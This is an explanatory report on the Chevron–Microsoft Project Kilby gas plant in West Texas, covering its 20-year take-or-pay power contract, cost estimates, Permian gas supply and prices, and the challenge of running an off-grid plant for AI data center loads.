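Several headlines made the agreement sound more advanced than it was. Reuters headlined its report "sign exclusive deal for power supply", but the companies had only agreed to negotiate one. The article itself was accurate and quoted the joint statement. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's AI Power Deal Could Lock In 2,500MW* used the more cautious "could", but there was no power deal yet, and the article attributed the figures to anonymous sources.

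BIC Magazine, an industrial trade publication, wrote that the companies had agreed to negotiate a $7 billion plant, as if they had announced the price themselves. It credited Bloomberg with the figure only later in the article. Bloomberg's headline, which described Microsoft as "in talks", and Fortune's description of an "exclusivity deal" both matched what the companies had said.

A contract did follow on 22 June 2026. Chevron called it a milestone toward the final investment decision, which it had yet to make.

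## The 20-year power purchase agreement and who bears which risk

Under the power purchase agreement of 22 June 2026, Energy Forge One sells electricity to Microsoft for 20 years. Chevron announced those terms that day, along with the plant's capacity of about 2.67 GW and a target of "mid-teen returns", but did not say how Microsoft would pay. Jeff Gustavson told investors in July, in Chevron's *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call* (2026), that the contract was take-or-pay. Microsoft therefore pays for the contracted amount whether or not it uses it.

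Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders don't know most of the terms that would matter in a dispute.

| Term | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Energy Forge One sells, Microsoft buys | Whether Chevron guarantees its subsidiary's obligations |
| Length | 20 years, with first power expected in 2028 | When the 20 years begin |
| Quantity | About 2.67 GW of firm capacity, built in phases | How much Microsoft must pay for in each phase |
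| Payment | Take-or-pay | The price, and whether it rises with inflation |
| Fuel | Natural gas from the Permian Basin | Who pays if gas becomes more expensive |
| Delay and outages | Nothing | Damages, and any limit on them |
| Ending early | Nothing | Who may terminate, when, and for what payment |
| Expansion | No agreement or negotiation beyond 2.67 GW as of 31 July | Whether Microsoft has first claim on later capacity |
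| Chevron's return | "Mid-teens", independent of commodity prices | Whether that is a return on the whole cost or only on the owners' share |

The start date of the 20-year term matters because the turbines will arrive in stages. RBN Energy, a consulting firm, reported from Chevron's slides that 12 smaller turbines will come first and seven larger ones later. The 12 smaller turbines, Titan 350s, produce about 460 MW together, roughly a sixth of the contracted amount, and Blum reported that the plant will not reach full output until 2031. The plant could therefore deliver "first power in 2028" while most of it is still under construction.

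Microsoft and Chevron both say they are paying for the plant. In Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026), Noelle Walsh wrote that her company was funding the new generation and the infrastructure around it. Chevron, however, has included Kilby in its capital budget. Most likely, Chevron and its partner will pay to build the plant, and Microsoft will repay them through its power bills.

### How a contract for a dedicated plant works

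The day after the announcement, in Chevron's *2026 J.P. Morgan Natural Resources Conference* (2026), Gustavson compared the contract to the company's liquefied natural gas (LNG) projects. An LNG plant costs billions of dollars and is of little use without long-term buyers, so its owner tends to sell the output before deciding to build. Gustavson also counted about 60 announced power projects of Kilby's size and type, very few of which had a signed contract.

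Contracts for gas plants usually separate the cost of having the plant from the cost of running it. The buyer pays a monthly capacity charge for each kilowatt the plant can deliver. This covers construction, the permanent staff and the owner's profit. The buyer also pays an energy charge, which covers wear and supplies, for each megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours) it takes. Under take-or-pay, the capacity charge stays the same even if the buyer uses less power.

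Fuel is the largest running cost, and contracts cover it in one of three ways. With a pass-through, the seller buys the gas and adds its cost to the bill. Under a tolling agreement, the buyer supplies the gas and pays the seller a fee to turn it into electricity. The seller can also charge one price that includes fuel, and gain or lose money when gas prices change. In the first two cases, the seller normally guarantees a heat rate, the fuel energy the plant burns to make one kilowatt-hour. If the plant burns more than that, the seller pays for the excess.

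An availability guarantee gives the seller a reason to keep the machines working. The seller might promise to have the contracted capacity ready for 97% of the hours in a year, and the capacity charge falls if it doesn't.

Each side also wants assurance that the other can pay, so these agreements may include credit support such as a bank letter of credit or a parent company guarantee. Chevron's announcement named Microsoft Corp. itself as the buyer, and Gustavson stressed its AAA credit rating, the highest possible. The seller is a limited liability company whose main asset will be an unfinished power plant. If it failed to deliver, Microsoft could normally claim only against that company, unless Chevron had guaranteed its obligations. A buyer of Microsoft's size would almost certainly have asked for such a guarantee.

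### Why a 2 GW campus might need 2.67 GW

Gustavson described the 2.67 GW as firm capacity, meaning power the seller must be able to deliver at any time, even with some machines out of service. If he meant that strictly, the machines' combined capacity must total more than 2.67 GW. By their makers' ratings, seven 7HAs and 12 Titans could produce about 2.5 GW to 3.5 GW, depending on the 7HA model, and less on hot days. The plant could deliver the contracted amount with one 7HA out of service if it used the largest model, but would fall short even with every machine running if it used the smallest.

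Neither company has explained why the contract is for 2.67 GW when the campus is 2 GW, but the most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. Data center companies often report only the power used by the computing equipment, but the site also needs power for cooling, lighting and pumps, and loses some in transformers and backup systems. At Crusoe's Abilene campus for Microsoft, the power plant is also about a third larger than the computing load.

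Microsoft plans to fill the cooling loop at Pecos once and then use no more water in normal operation. Cooling systems that don't evaporate water generally need more electricity for fans and chillers, and they need the most on hot afternoons, when gas turbines produce the least.

Even so, 2.67 GW is a third more than 2 GW, and large modern data centers typically use 10% to 25% more power than their computers do over a year, though the peak overhead is higher. Part of the difference may be room for growth, since Gustavson said Microsoft's needs continue to increase. It may also be a reserve, because 670 MW is about the output of two of the large turbines. In that case, 2 GW would be the whole campus's demand, and "firm" would describe the full 2.67 GW only loosely.

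Microsoft has no agreed price for power beyond what the contract covers. If the campus needs more, Microsoft will have to negotiate with the owner of the only plant on the site. In *Chevron to build gas-fired West Texas power plant, supply Microsoft*, De Lombaerde quotes Gustavson's condition for further projects: "a returns equation that works for our company and our shareholders".

### An illustrative price

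The price is secret, but the reported $7 billion cost and the target return allow a rough estimate. The estimate treats the cost like a mortgage, with equal yearly payments that repay it and provide a return on the unpaid balance. For a return *r* over *n* years, the yearly payment is the cost multiplied by *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). At a 15% return over 20 years, that factor is about 0.16, so $7 billion requires about $1.12 billion a year.

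That comes to a capital cost of about $48 per MWh if the plant runs at full power all year and produces 23.4 million MWh. If the campus drew a steady 2 GW, it would use 75% of the capacity and the capital cost would rise to $64 per MWh. Fuel, operations and tax would be extra.

| Average use of the 2.67 GW | Electricity per year | Illustrative capital cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.4 million MWh | $48 |
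| 75% | 17.5 million MWh | $64 |
| 50% | 11.7 million MWh | $96 |
| 25% | 5.8 million MWh | $191 |

Microsoft would pay the same $1.12 billion in every row.

The estimate depends on what the plant costs and when the owners spend the money. The unconfirmed $7 billion figure was for 2.5 GW, or about $2,800 per kilowatt. At that rate, 2.67 GW would cost about $7.5 billion, and the first two prices would be $51 and $68. The formula assumes that the plant starts earning as soon as the owners have spent the money. If they spent it evenly over the three years before any revenue, they would need about a quarter more.

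Chevron has not said whether "mid-teens" means the return on the whole investment or only on the owners' share. If it means only the owners' share, the price could be lower. Gustavson said the contract would allow project financing, in which lenders cover much of the cost and rely on the plant's income for repayment. Suppose lenders provided 60% of the money at 6.5% interest and the owners' 40% had to earn 15%. The average return would then be about 10%, and the capital cost would drop to $35 per MWh at full use and $47 at 75%.

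At $2,800 per kilowatt, Kilby looks expensive. American utilities and developers commonly quoted $2,000 to $2,500 for new combined-cycle plants in 2025, about twice the price a few years earlier. Kilby is probably a simple-cycle plant, which should cost less. The reported sum may include batteries, gas pipes or spare machines, or be based on an earlier design that had steam turbines.

Texas wholesale power averaged roughly $30 to $35 per MWh in 2024 and 2025, including fuel. Kilby's capital cost alone would exceed that, and with another $15 to $30 for fuel and operations, its power would cost Microsoft about $80 to $95 per MWh at 75% use. But a wholesale buyer also has to get a grid connection and pay for delivery. A closer comparison is Microsoft's 20-year contract for the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which analysts in 2024 put at about $100 to $115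 per MWh. Kilby's power would be expensive for Texas, but less than Microsoft apparently agreed to pay in Pennsylvania for dependable power.

The premium is small compared with the cost of waiting for power. An extra $10 per MWh would cost Microsoft about $175 million a year at a steady 2 GW. The buildings and chips for each gigawatt of AI computing cost tens of billions of dollars and generate no revenue without power.

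### Delay and cost overruns

The seller normally bears the risk of late construction. Contracts often set delay damages, a fixed sum for each day past the agreed date, up to a limit. Kilby's schedule had already slipped before the contract. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chevron expected to make its investment decision in early 2026 instead of at the end of 2025. That delay probably cost Chevron nothing, but a delay under the contract might.

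A delay would lower the return to Chevron and its partner, on top of any damages. If they had spent the full $7 billion and the payments in the illustration began a year late, their return would fall from 15% to about 13%. A 20% cost overrun would reduce the return more than the delay, to about 12%. The owners would bear that loss too, unless the contract lets them raise the price. Gustavson said on 23 June that Chevron still had to finalize some cost estimates with its contractors, so it signed with Microsoft before it knew exactly what the plant would cost. For this reason, some contracts allow the price to change until the investment decision.

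Owners try to pass these risks to their contractors, which is easier when one company is responsible for the whole project. Evergy's *Quarterly Status Report* (2026) describes a common alternative at a 710 MW gas plant in Kansas. Kiewit designs and builds the plant, but Mitsubishi supplies the main generating equipment under a separate contract. If a turbine arrives late under this arrangement, the builder can usually claim extra time and money from the owner, who then has to recover it from the manufacturer. Responsibility is probably split the same way at Kilby, because its developers reserved the large turbines before they had chosen a site.

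Chevron could also decide not to build. It made its investment decision subject to "other necessary conditions", and *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026) still called the plant "proposed" on the day of the announcement. Contracts signed at this stage usually set a date after which either side can leave if the conditions have not been met. If Chevron left, Microsoft would have a half-planned campus and no power for it. Take-or-pay also gives Chevron little protection until the plant is ready, since a buyer does not normally pay for capacity that does not exist.

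### Outages

Once the plant is running, the seller usually bears the cost of breakdowns because the buyer pays a lower capacity charge. In the illustration, Microsoft would pay about $93 million a month. A large turbine of about 320 MW is 12% of the contracted capacity, so losing one for a month with no spare would cost the owners about $11 million.

Microsoft's own loss could be many times larger, because its chips would stand idle. Sellers almost never agree to cover a customer's lost business, and they limit their total liability. The contract can give Chevron a strong reason to avoid outages, but Microsoft would still bear most of the financial damage from a long one, which is presumably why it wanted firm capacity.

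Extreme weather complicates the division of risk. Contracts usually excuse a seller for events beyond its control, known as force majeure. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas wells and power plants failed together, and companies went to court over whether the storm excused them. At Kilby, whether the seller is excused may depend on who supplies the fuel. A seller that has promised to provide gas has a weaker claim to be excused when the gas stops than one that only converts the buyer's gas into electricity.

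### What "independent of commodity prices" implies about fuel

Chevron describes its income from the deal as independent of commodity prices, which suggests that Microsoft bears the gas price risk. A simple-cycle plant burns roughly 9 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh, so each $1 increase in the price per million Btu adds about $9 per MWh to the fuel cost, or about $160 million a year at a steady 2 GW. If Chevron had quoted a single price including fuel and then had to buy gas on the market, a $3 increase would take more than 40% of the $1.12 billion that repays its investment.

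A pass-through or tolling agreement would fit the description much better. The timing also supports this, since Gustavson said after the signing that there was "a little bit of work to do on the gas supply". Promising a price that included fuel before arranging that supply would have been risky for Chevron, though less so than for most developers because Chevron is a big gas producer.

Chevron could also have promised gas from its own wells at a fixed price. Kilby's accounts would then show a steady profit, but Chevron as a whole would still be exposed to gas prices. It would lose the chance to sell that gas for more when market prices rose, and Microsoft would be paying it more than the market price when they fell.

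If fuel costs are passed through to Microsoft, it gets the benefit of cheap West Texas gas. Chevron gains indirectly, because a low fuel bill lets it charge more for capacity and still offer a competitive total price. Microsoft would be betting that the gas stays cheap for 20 years. Joulent's Brian Boland told Argus Media that even surging demand from data centers was unlikely to change the region's gas prices much, but his company sells power plants that depend on gas staying cheap.

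Income from Kilby would do little to stabilize Chevron's results. The company's adjusted earnings were $9.2 billion higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, mostly because of higher oil and fuel prices. That increase is about eight times Microsoft's illustrative annual payments, of which Chevron may receive only half.

### Changes in the law

A new law could make the plant more expensive to run. In power contracts, the seller often bears the cost of ordinary changes, such as a higher payroll tax. The two sides negotiate harder over environmental rules because compliance can be very expensive. They may agree that the buyer pays, or that they share the cost above a certain amount.

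Future carbon regulation is the obvious risk at Kilby. A simple-cycle plant emits about half a ton of carbon dioxide per MWh, so a carbon price of $50 a ton would add roughly $25 per MWh, about half the capital cost per MWh at full use. The United States has no national carbon price, but the 20-year contract will span several presidencies. Chevron does not plan to capture the emissions from the start. Krimmel (2026), in *Chevron is building a truly massive natural gas plant for Microsoft*, found in the company's air permit filings that it had ruled out carbon capture on economic grounds. If a later government required carbon capture, a take-or-pay clause alone would not settle who pays for the equipment.

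### Whether the contract could outlast the need for the site

Operators replace AI chips after about five or six years, so Microsoft would have to refit the campus about three times during the 20-year contract. It could also come to need less of the campus's power if demand for AI fell, chips became more efficient, or it came to prefer sites closer to its customers. Microsoft has changed its data center plans before. In April 2025, it paused a planned $1 billion project in Ohio.

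Take-or-pay moves most of this risk from Chevron to Microsoft. In the illustration, the payments cover the $7 billion after a little over six years. If Microsoft stopped paying after ten years and owed nothing more, the owners would still have earned about 9.6% a year, though that is well below their target. A collapse in demand would hurt them badly only if it came in the first few years and Microsoft could get out of the contract.

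Buyers have not always honored contracts that require them to pay even if they don't take the gas. When the pandemic cut gas demand in 2020, buyers canceled many American LNG cargoes and still paid the fixed fees, as their contracts required. American gas pipeline companies had made similar take-or-pay promises to producers, but when demand and prices fell in the 1980s, they owed more than they could pay. Many producers settled for a fraction of what their contracts entitled them to.

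Microsoft is in a far stronger financial position than those pipelines. Its AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year in early 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and customers had committed to $627 billion of future purchases across its commercial business. The illustrative payments are about 3% of that AI revenue. But OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the committed purchases in January, and a slump that emptied the Pecos campus would probably also make it harder for OpenAI to pay. Even then, Microsoft could cover the bill from its older software businesses.

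The unpublished termination clause is a larger uncertainty than Microsoft's credit. Microsoft wrote that the investment was designed to let it "adjust capacity over time as demand evolves", and its law firm, Orrick, described a structure "designed to scale with customer demand". Both phrases seem inconsistent with a fixed commitment to 2.67 GW, though they may refer only to the pace of construction or to later expansion. If Microsoft can cancel some of the large turbines before they are built, the take-or-pay commitment is smaller than Chevron's description suggests. Gustavson called the contract "firm", which makes such a cancellation right less likely.

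If the full commitment holds, Microsoft would have good reason to keep using Pecos even in a slump. It would owe the capacity charge anyway, so running the campus would add only fuel and other operating expenses. It would save more by closing other data centers where it could stop paying for power. It could also look for another tenant, as Crusoe did at Abilene.

Selling the electricity would recover less. The plant has no other buyer until it connects to the grid, which Chevron's slides put in 2030 or 2031. If it then ran at 75% of capacity and earned $20 per MWh above its fuel and running costs, it would make about $350 million a year, less than a third of the illustrative capacity charge.

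## Supplying the plant with gas from the Permian Basin

Project Kilby will run on associated gas, which is natural gas that comes up with oil. The Permian Basin often produces more of it than the region's pipelines can carry away. For more than four months in 2026, the price was below zero at the Waha Hub, the pipeline junction where traders set the price of Permian gas, so sellers were paying buyers to take it.

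### Why Permian gas is cheap

Permian producers drill mainly for oil, and gas comes up with it. Oil brings in most of a well's revenue, so its price largely determines how much they pump. By early April 2026, the war with Iran had pushed crude above $100 a barrel. Producers' combined revenue from oil and gas was more than 50% above its prewar level despite steep losses on gas, according to OPIS's *The Permian Drilling Paradox of Negative Gas Prices and Resilient Oil Economics*. Producers responded by running about 10% more oil rigs, which added to the gas surplus.

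A producer cannot easily stop the gas and keep the oil, because both come up the same well. Closing the well can also damage the reservoir or breach a lease. Many drillers once burned off unwanted gas, but stricter environmental rules now limit that. Marcellus Drilling News' *Low Permian NatGas Price Causes Some Oil Drillers to Shut In Wells* (June 2026) reported that some companies had nevertheless closed wells because their losses had become too large.

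Permian gas output has more than doubled since 2018, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Pipeline companies have kept adding capacity, but growing output has repeatedly filled it. When the pipelines are full, maintenance on a single line can make the local price collapse. Producers with reserved pipeline space can still sell their gas on the coast, but the others have to find a local buyer or pay someone to take it.

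The table compares Waha with Henry Hub, the Louisiana pipeline junction that provides the national benchmark price. The Waha figures are Reuters counts and averages published in EnergyNow's *US Natgas Prices at Waha Turn Positive for First Time Since February* (2026) and BOE Report (2025). The Henry Hub figures come from EIA's November *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

| Year | Days with Waha below zero | Average Waha price per million Btu | Average Henry Hub price per million Btu |
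|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $0.77 | $2.19 |
| 2025 | 39 | $1.15 | $3.53 |
| 2026 | 99 by 16 June | −$2.19 by 16 June | $3.37 (full-year forecast) |

Counts of days with negative prices differ between price services. Fortune (2024) cited S&P data showing 57 by the end of July 2024, more than Reuters counted in the whole year. The counts are therefore useful mainly for comparing years within one series.

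The 2026 slump was the longest since Argus began assessing the Waha price in 2008. The price averaged −$3.45 per million Btu from 4 February to 12 June, with a low of −$9.45 on 24 April, according to *New US pipeline brings relief to Permian gas prices* (Swanson, 2026). It turned positive in mid-June, after an expansion of the Gulf Coast Express pipeline opened. Hot weather and the end of restrictions on another pipeline also helped. Swanson's figures imply that the price averaged about $1.31 in the second half of June.

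### How much gas the plant needs

The amount of gas Kilby burns will depend on its heat rate. At a steady 2 GW, the plant would produce 48 million kilowatt-hours a day. At an illustrative heat rate of 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, it would need 408 billion Btu of gas a day. A cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the plant would burn about 0.39 billion cubic feet a day (Bcf/d).

The ratings of the actual turbines give a somewhat higher figure. A GE Vernova 7HA is about 42.5% efficient in simple cycle. A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so the turbine burns about 8,000 Btu of gas to make one. Manufacturers' ratings exclude the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapor, but gas sellers charge for it. Including that heat adds about 11% and brings the heat rate to 8,900 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

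| Machine or design | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Gas burned at 2 GW | Fuel cost per MWh with gas at $1 | Fuel cost per MWh with gas at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative plant | 8,500 | 0.39 Bcf/d | $8.50 | $25.50 |
| 7HA, simple cycle | 8,900 | 0.41 Bcf/d | $8.90 | $26.70 |
| Titan 350 | 9,500 | 0.44 Bcf/d | $9.50 | $28.50 |
| 7HA, combined cycle | 6,000 | 0.28 Bcf/d | $6.00 | $18.00 |

Actual consumption will probably be higher than these figures. Turbines are less efficient on hot days and when they run below full power, as some of Kilby's will have to do to keep capacity in reserve.

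Joulent's Brian Boland told Argus that the Permian produces just over 25 Bcf/d. Kilby would use about 1.6% of that at 2 GW and 2.2% at its full 2.67 GW. The EIA projected a higher output of 30.1 Bcf/d for November 2026, probably because its figure includes liquids that processing plants later remove.

If the gas price rose from $1 to $3 per million Btu, a simple-cycle plant's fuel would cost about $18 more per MWh, or $310 million more a year at a steady output of 2 GW. That would raise the illustrative total cost of Kilby's power from about $80 to $98 per MWh. A combined-cycle plant's fuel would cost $12 more per MWh, or $210 million more a year.

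If Chevron has chosen a simple-cycle plant, it is therefore betting partly on cheap gas. Steam turbines would save about $50 million a year in fuel with gas at $1, which may not justify their cost. At $3, they would save about $150 million. When the price is negative, the less efficient plant has an advantage because its owner is paid to burn more gas. Chevron may not mind the risk of higher prices, because Microsoft probably pays for the fuel.

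### Chevron's wells and the Waha Hub

Chevron will build the 20-mile branch pipeline to the Waha Hub, but it has not said how much of the gas will come from its own wells.

Chevron produces enough gas in the Permian to supply the whole plant. At 2 GW, Kilby needs 0.41 Bcf/d, or about 68,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day at the industry's usual conversion of 6,000 cubic feet per barrel. That is about 7% of Chevron's Permian output of about 1 million barrels a day. Much of that output is oil, but if only a quarter were gas, Chevron would still produce more than three times the gas Kilby needs.

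Chevron may not be free to send all of that gas to Kilby. Some of it comes from wells that other companies operate, and some may be committed to pipelines or other buyers. Output from shale wells also falls quickly, so a 20-year supply depends on wells Chevron has yet to drill. The company plans to keep its Permian output roughly level, which would be enough for Kilby if gas's share of that output does not fall. OPIS notes that gas makes up a growing share of the basin's output.

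The connection to Waha makes the plant less dependent on Chevron's wells. Many producers send gas to the hub after it has been processed to remove liquids and impurities, so Chevron could buy gas there if its own supply fell short. Chevron could also deliver gas to the hub at one point and withdraw the same amount at another, so it would not need a separate pipeline from its wells to Kilby.

The fuel supply will be secure once the lateral pipeline is finished and Chevron has a contract for firm delivery, which obliges the supplier to provide gas even when it is scarce. In June, Chevron said it still had some work to do on the gas supply. In its July update on Kilby, Chevron mentioned progress on permits and engineering but did not say whether the gas supply work was complete.

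### Whether the gas will stay cheap for 20 years

Boland argues that gas prices will stay low because oil production will keep bringing up surplus gas. He also thinks the Permian produces too much gas for data centers to change its price much.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the local price depends on the small gap between output and pipeline capacity. The Gulf Coast Express expansion added only 0.57 Bcf/d, about 2% of Permian output, but helped end four months of negative prices. At 2 GW, Kilby would remove about 70% as much gas from the local market as the expansion does. Joulent's 25 GW of planned projects would burn about 5 Bcf/d if they all used simple-cycle turbines, though some would be in other regions.

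New pipelines are the most immediate threat to the surplus. The table is based on Swanson's July list and adds an earlier date for the first phase of Hugh Brinson, from SynMax's *NG Daily Production Increase Analysis* (2026), and a newly approved pipeline, Permian Link, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Gas Withdrawals Hit Record as Pipeline for Hyperscaler Targets 2030* (2026).

| Pipeline | Where the gas goes | Capacity (Bcf/d) | Opened or due |
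|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Coast Express expansion | South Texas | 0.6 | June 2026 |
| Hugh Brinson, phase 1 | Dallas area | 1.5 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Blackcomb | South Texas | 2.5 | Second half of 2026 |
| Hugh Brinson, phase 2 | Dallas area | 0.7 | Early 2027 |
| Wahalajara expansion | Mexico | 0.3 | Early 2027 |
| Eiger | Katy, near Houston | 3.7 | Mid-2028 |
| Desert Southwest | New Mexico and Arizona | 2.3 | Late 2029 |
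| Permian Link | Power plants for an unnamed hyperscaler | 2.8 | Third quarter of 2030 |

Together, these projects could carry 14.4 Bcf/d, about half of what the Permian now produces. In August 2026, investors also approved Solitude, a pair of 48-inch pipelines to Katy, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Devon Spends Big to Move Gas* (2026). Solitude could add about 7 Bcf/d, judging by the capacity of Eiger, which has the same diameter.

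Past pipelines have raised Waha gas prices only temporarily. Prices were mostly negative from March to August 2024 and recovered when the Matterhorn pipeline opened. According to S&P Global, they stayed above zero for less than a month before turning negative again in October. An expansion of Matterhorn raised prices in November 2025, but RBN Energy reported that they had fallen to −$6.09 by mid-December.

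Producers also expect the current relief to be fragile. In June 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked executives at 24 Permian companies when there would be enough pipelines to keep Waha prices positive even during maintenance. Two-thirds said not before 2027. Over a longer period, this history supports Boland only if producers keep increasing output fast enough to fill much larger pipelines than before.

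The surplus has disappeared for years at a time. Reuters counted no days with negative prices in 2021 or 2022 and only one in 2023. Waha averaged $2.88 from 2021 to 2025, and because prices were so low in the last two years, the first three must have averaged about $4.16. The February 2021 freeze and the high gas prices of 2022 explain part of that higher average. Still, $3 gas at Waha is well within the range of recent prices.

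More pipelines will also tie Waha's price more closely to prices on the coast, where exporters of liquefied natural gas (LNG) compete for supplies. The EIA expects American LNG exports to rise from 15.1 Bcf/d in 2025 to 19 Bcf/d in 2027. Richard Kinder, executive chairman of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, predicted that export plants would need over 34 Bcf/d by 2030, up from 19.8 Bcf/d in 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026). That increase would roughly equal the combined capacity of all the pipelines in the table. Kinder's company profits from such growth, but foreign buyers have a strong reason to want American gas, because gas in Europe and East Asia cost more than $28 per million Btu in October 2026.

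Other data centers will compete for the same gas. Permian Link alone could carry about seven times as much gas as Kilby would burn at 2 GW. RBN Energy (2026) reported that Kinder Morgan has cited estimates of 153 GW of new American gas-fired power plants over the next several years, many of them for data centers.

So far, national production has kept pace with demand. In November, the EIA forecast that Henry Hub would average $2.88 in 2027, down from $3.37 in 2026, because output would grow faster than demand. But in February, its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) had forecast almost $4.40 for 2027. Prices at Waha have also been hard to predict. In December 2025, traders priced gas there for February 2026 at more than $1.80, according to S&P Global, but the price fell below zero on February 4. Given errors this large within a year, no forecast can reliably establish what gas will cost over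 20 years.

Boland's argument also depends on oil prices. A long fall would reduce drilling, and therefore the supply of associated gas, just as larger pipelines were competing for what remained.

Kilby's gas will probably stay cheaper than gas on the coast, because coastal buyers also pay for transport. That advantage could last for decades, but it may be well under a dollar per million Btu once the pipelines have spare capacity. The near-zero prices of 2024 to 2026 are much less likely to last. With national prices around $3, $2 to $2.50 at Waha seems a more reasonable assumption for the years after 2028.

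### Winter storms and the single pipeline

A gas shortage during a freeze would do more damage than a high price. Wells bring up water along with gas, and in severe cold the water can freeze and block the wellhead or the pipes, which the industry calls a freeze-off. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, Texas gas production fell by almost half within days. Many power plants ran short of fuel, and others froze. ERCOT, which runs the grid that serves most of Texas, ordered blackouts that left millions of people without electricity.

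The blackouts then made the gas shortage worse. Many compressors and processing plants run on electricity, and some lost power because their owners had not registered them as critical. A blackout on the public grid could likewise stop the equipment that supplies Kilby's gas, even though the plant itself will start without a grid connection.

Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires power plants and critical gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather. State inspectors check them, and violations can bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The law also led regulators to map the gas facilities that power plants depend on, so that utilities can avoid cutting power to those facilities. The power plant rules apply to plants that serve the ERCOT grid, so Kilby may not have to follow them until it connects, though Chevron and Microsoft would have good reason to meet the same standard before then.

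Better preparation does not prevent every freeze-off. Winter Storm Fern stopped as much as 18.3 Bcf/d of American gas production in January 2026, according to an article title listed in Myers's *Gulf Coast Express expansion begins commissioning*. That was about a sixth of national output. The figure covers the whole country, so it does not show how well the Texas rules worked.

The Henry Hub price reached $30.72 on 23 January, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Natural Gas Spot Prices at the Henry Hub* (2026). At that price, a day's fuel for Kilby at 2 GW would cost about $13 million, compared with about $430,000 at $1. Microsoft could afford a few such days, but having no gas to buy would be a much bigger problem.

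The Waha Hub offers good protection if one producer or processing plant fails, but less in a storm that freezes wells across the basin. The lateral is the only gas connection to the plant that the companies have described, and neither Chevron nor Joulent has announced fuel storage at the site. If the lateral broke, the gas left in a 20-mile pipeline would last an hour or two at most. The planned batteries are meant to cover sudden changes in demand and machine failures, not days without gas.

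On-site storage would have to be very large. Running the plant at 2 GW for four days would take about 1.7 billion cubic feet of gas, or some 12 million gallons of diesel if Chevron bought turbines that can burn either fuel. Renting space in the region's underground salt caverns, which already store gas, would be cheaper. That would help when wells freeze, but the gas would still have to reach Kilby through a working pipeline.

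## Running a data center without the grid and connecting it later

Until Kilby joins the Texas grid, its own turbines and batteries will have to match the campus's demand at every moment. The wires don't store electricity, so any mismatch immediately changes the speed of the turbines.

### How an isolated plant keeps supply and demand equal

American power systems run on alternating current that completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). This frequency depends on how fast the generators turn. If the data center draws more power than the turbines produce, the extra energy comes from their heavy spinning rotors, which slow down, and if it draws less, the rotors speed up. Protective switches disconnect generators and computers if the frequency moves more than slightly away from 60 Hz.

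A spinning rotor has inertia, meaning it resists changes in speed, which gives the operators a little time. The frequency initially falls at a rate equal to the missing power times 60, divided by twice the energy stored in the rotors. Suppose Kilby has 2,500 MW of turbines running, each with enough energy in its rotor to supply its full output for five seconds, a typical figure. If a 380 MW turbine fails, the others have 10,600 megawatt-seconds stored in their rotors, so the frequency initially falls by about 1.1 Hz per second. On the public grid in Texas, automatic switches start cutting off customers at 59.3 Hz. Kilby would reach that level in about two-thirds of a second.

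The same failure would hardly matter on the ERCOT grid, where spinning machines store at least 100,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. The frequency would fall by about a tenth of a hertz per second at most, and hundreds of other machines would help restore it.

Plants normally replace lost power with spinning reserve, the unused capacity of generators that are already running. But a gas turbine needs several seconds to increase its output substantially, which is too slow for Kilby. Batteries, which Joulent's Brian Boland described to Argus as a "synthetic reserve", can respond in a fraction of a second. They also save fuel, because the plant can run fewer turbines closer to full power, where they are most efficient.

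The batteries only have to last until another turbine can take over, roughly 10 to 30 minutes if it starts from a standstill. Replacing 380 MW for half an hour requires 190 MWh of storage. Neither Chevron nor Joulent has announced the size of the batteries.

If the reserves run out, the last resort is load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the system running. A public grid operator can rotate the cuts among neighborhoods, but Kilby has only one customer, so Microsoft would have to shut down part of the campus or slow its chips.

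Slowing the chips provides only limited help. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses at a 150 MW data center to lower the chips' power limits when electrical equipment nears its capacity. The system averages its measurements over seven seconds, so it could not stop a sudden fall in frequency. In one test, it reduced the average power of low-priority servers by about 7%. The same reduction across a 2 GW campus would cut demand by about 140 MW, which is less than half the output of a large turbine, though it would make the batteries last longer.

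An isolated plant also has to be able to restart itself after a total shutdown. Large turbines need outside power to start turning, which other plants supply on a grid. At Kilby, that power would have to come from the batteries, the smaller turbines or a separate generator.

### Why AI training is a hard load

When a company trains an AI model, thousands of chips work on parts of the same calculation, stop to exchange results, and start again together, so their power use rises and falls at the same time. A city's demand changes more slowly because millions of people switch things on and off at different times.

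The power draw of an Nvidia H100 chip drops by 80% within milliseconds when it pauses computing to communicate, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI servers. If 50,000 of these chips, each using about 700 watts, paused at once, demand would fall by 28 MW. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reports that swings at the largest data centers can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Demand also changes abruptly when a training job starts, saves its progress or crashes.

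Public measurements at this scale are scarce. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (August 2025) relied on models because nobody had published data from the next generation of data centers. Ardestani and colleagues have since reported measurements from Meta's cluster of 83,000 newer Nvidia chips, but the Pecos campus will be about 13 times as large as that data center.

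If half of the 2 GW campus worked on one training job and that half's power use fell by 40% at each pause, demand would drop by 400 MW. With 2,500 MW of turbines running, the frequency would start to rise by almost 1 Hz per second. The disturbance would be about as severe as losing a large turbine, but it could happen every few seconds instead of a few times a year.

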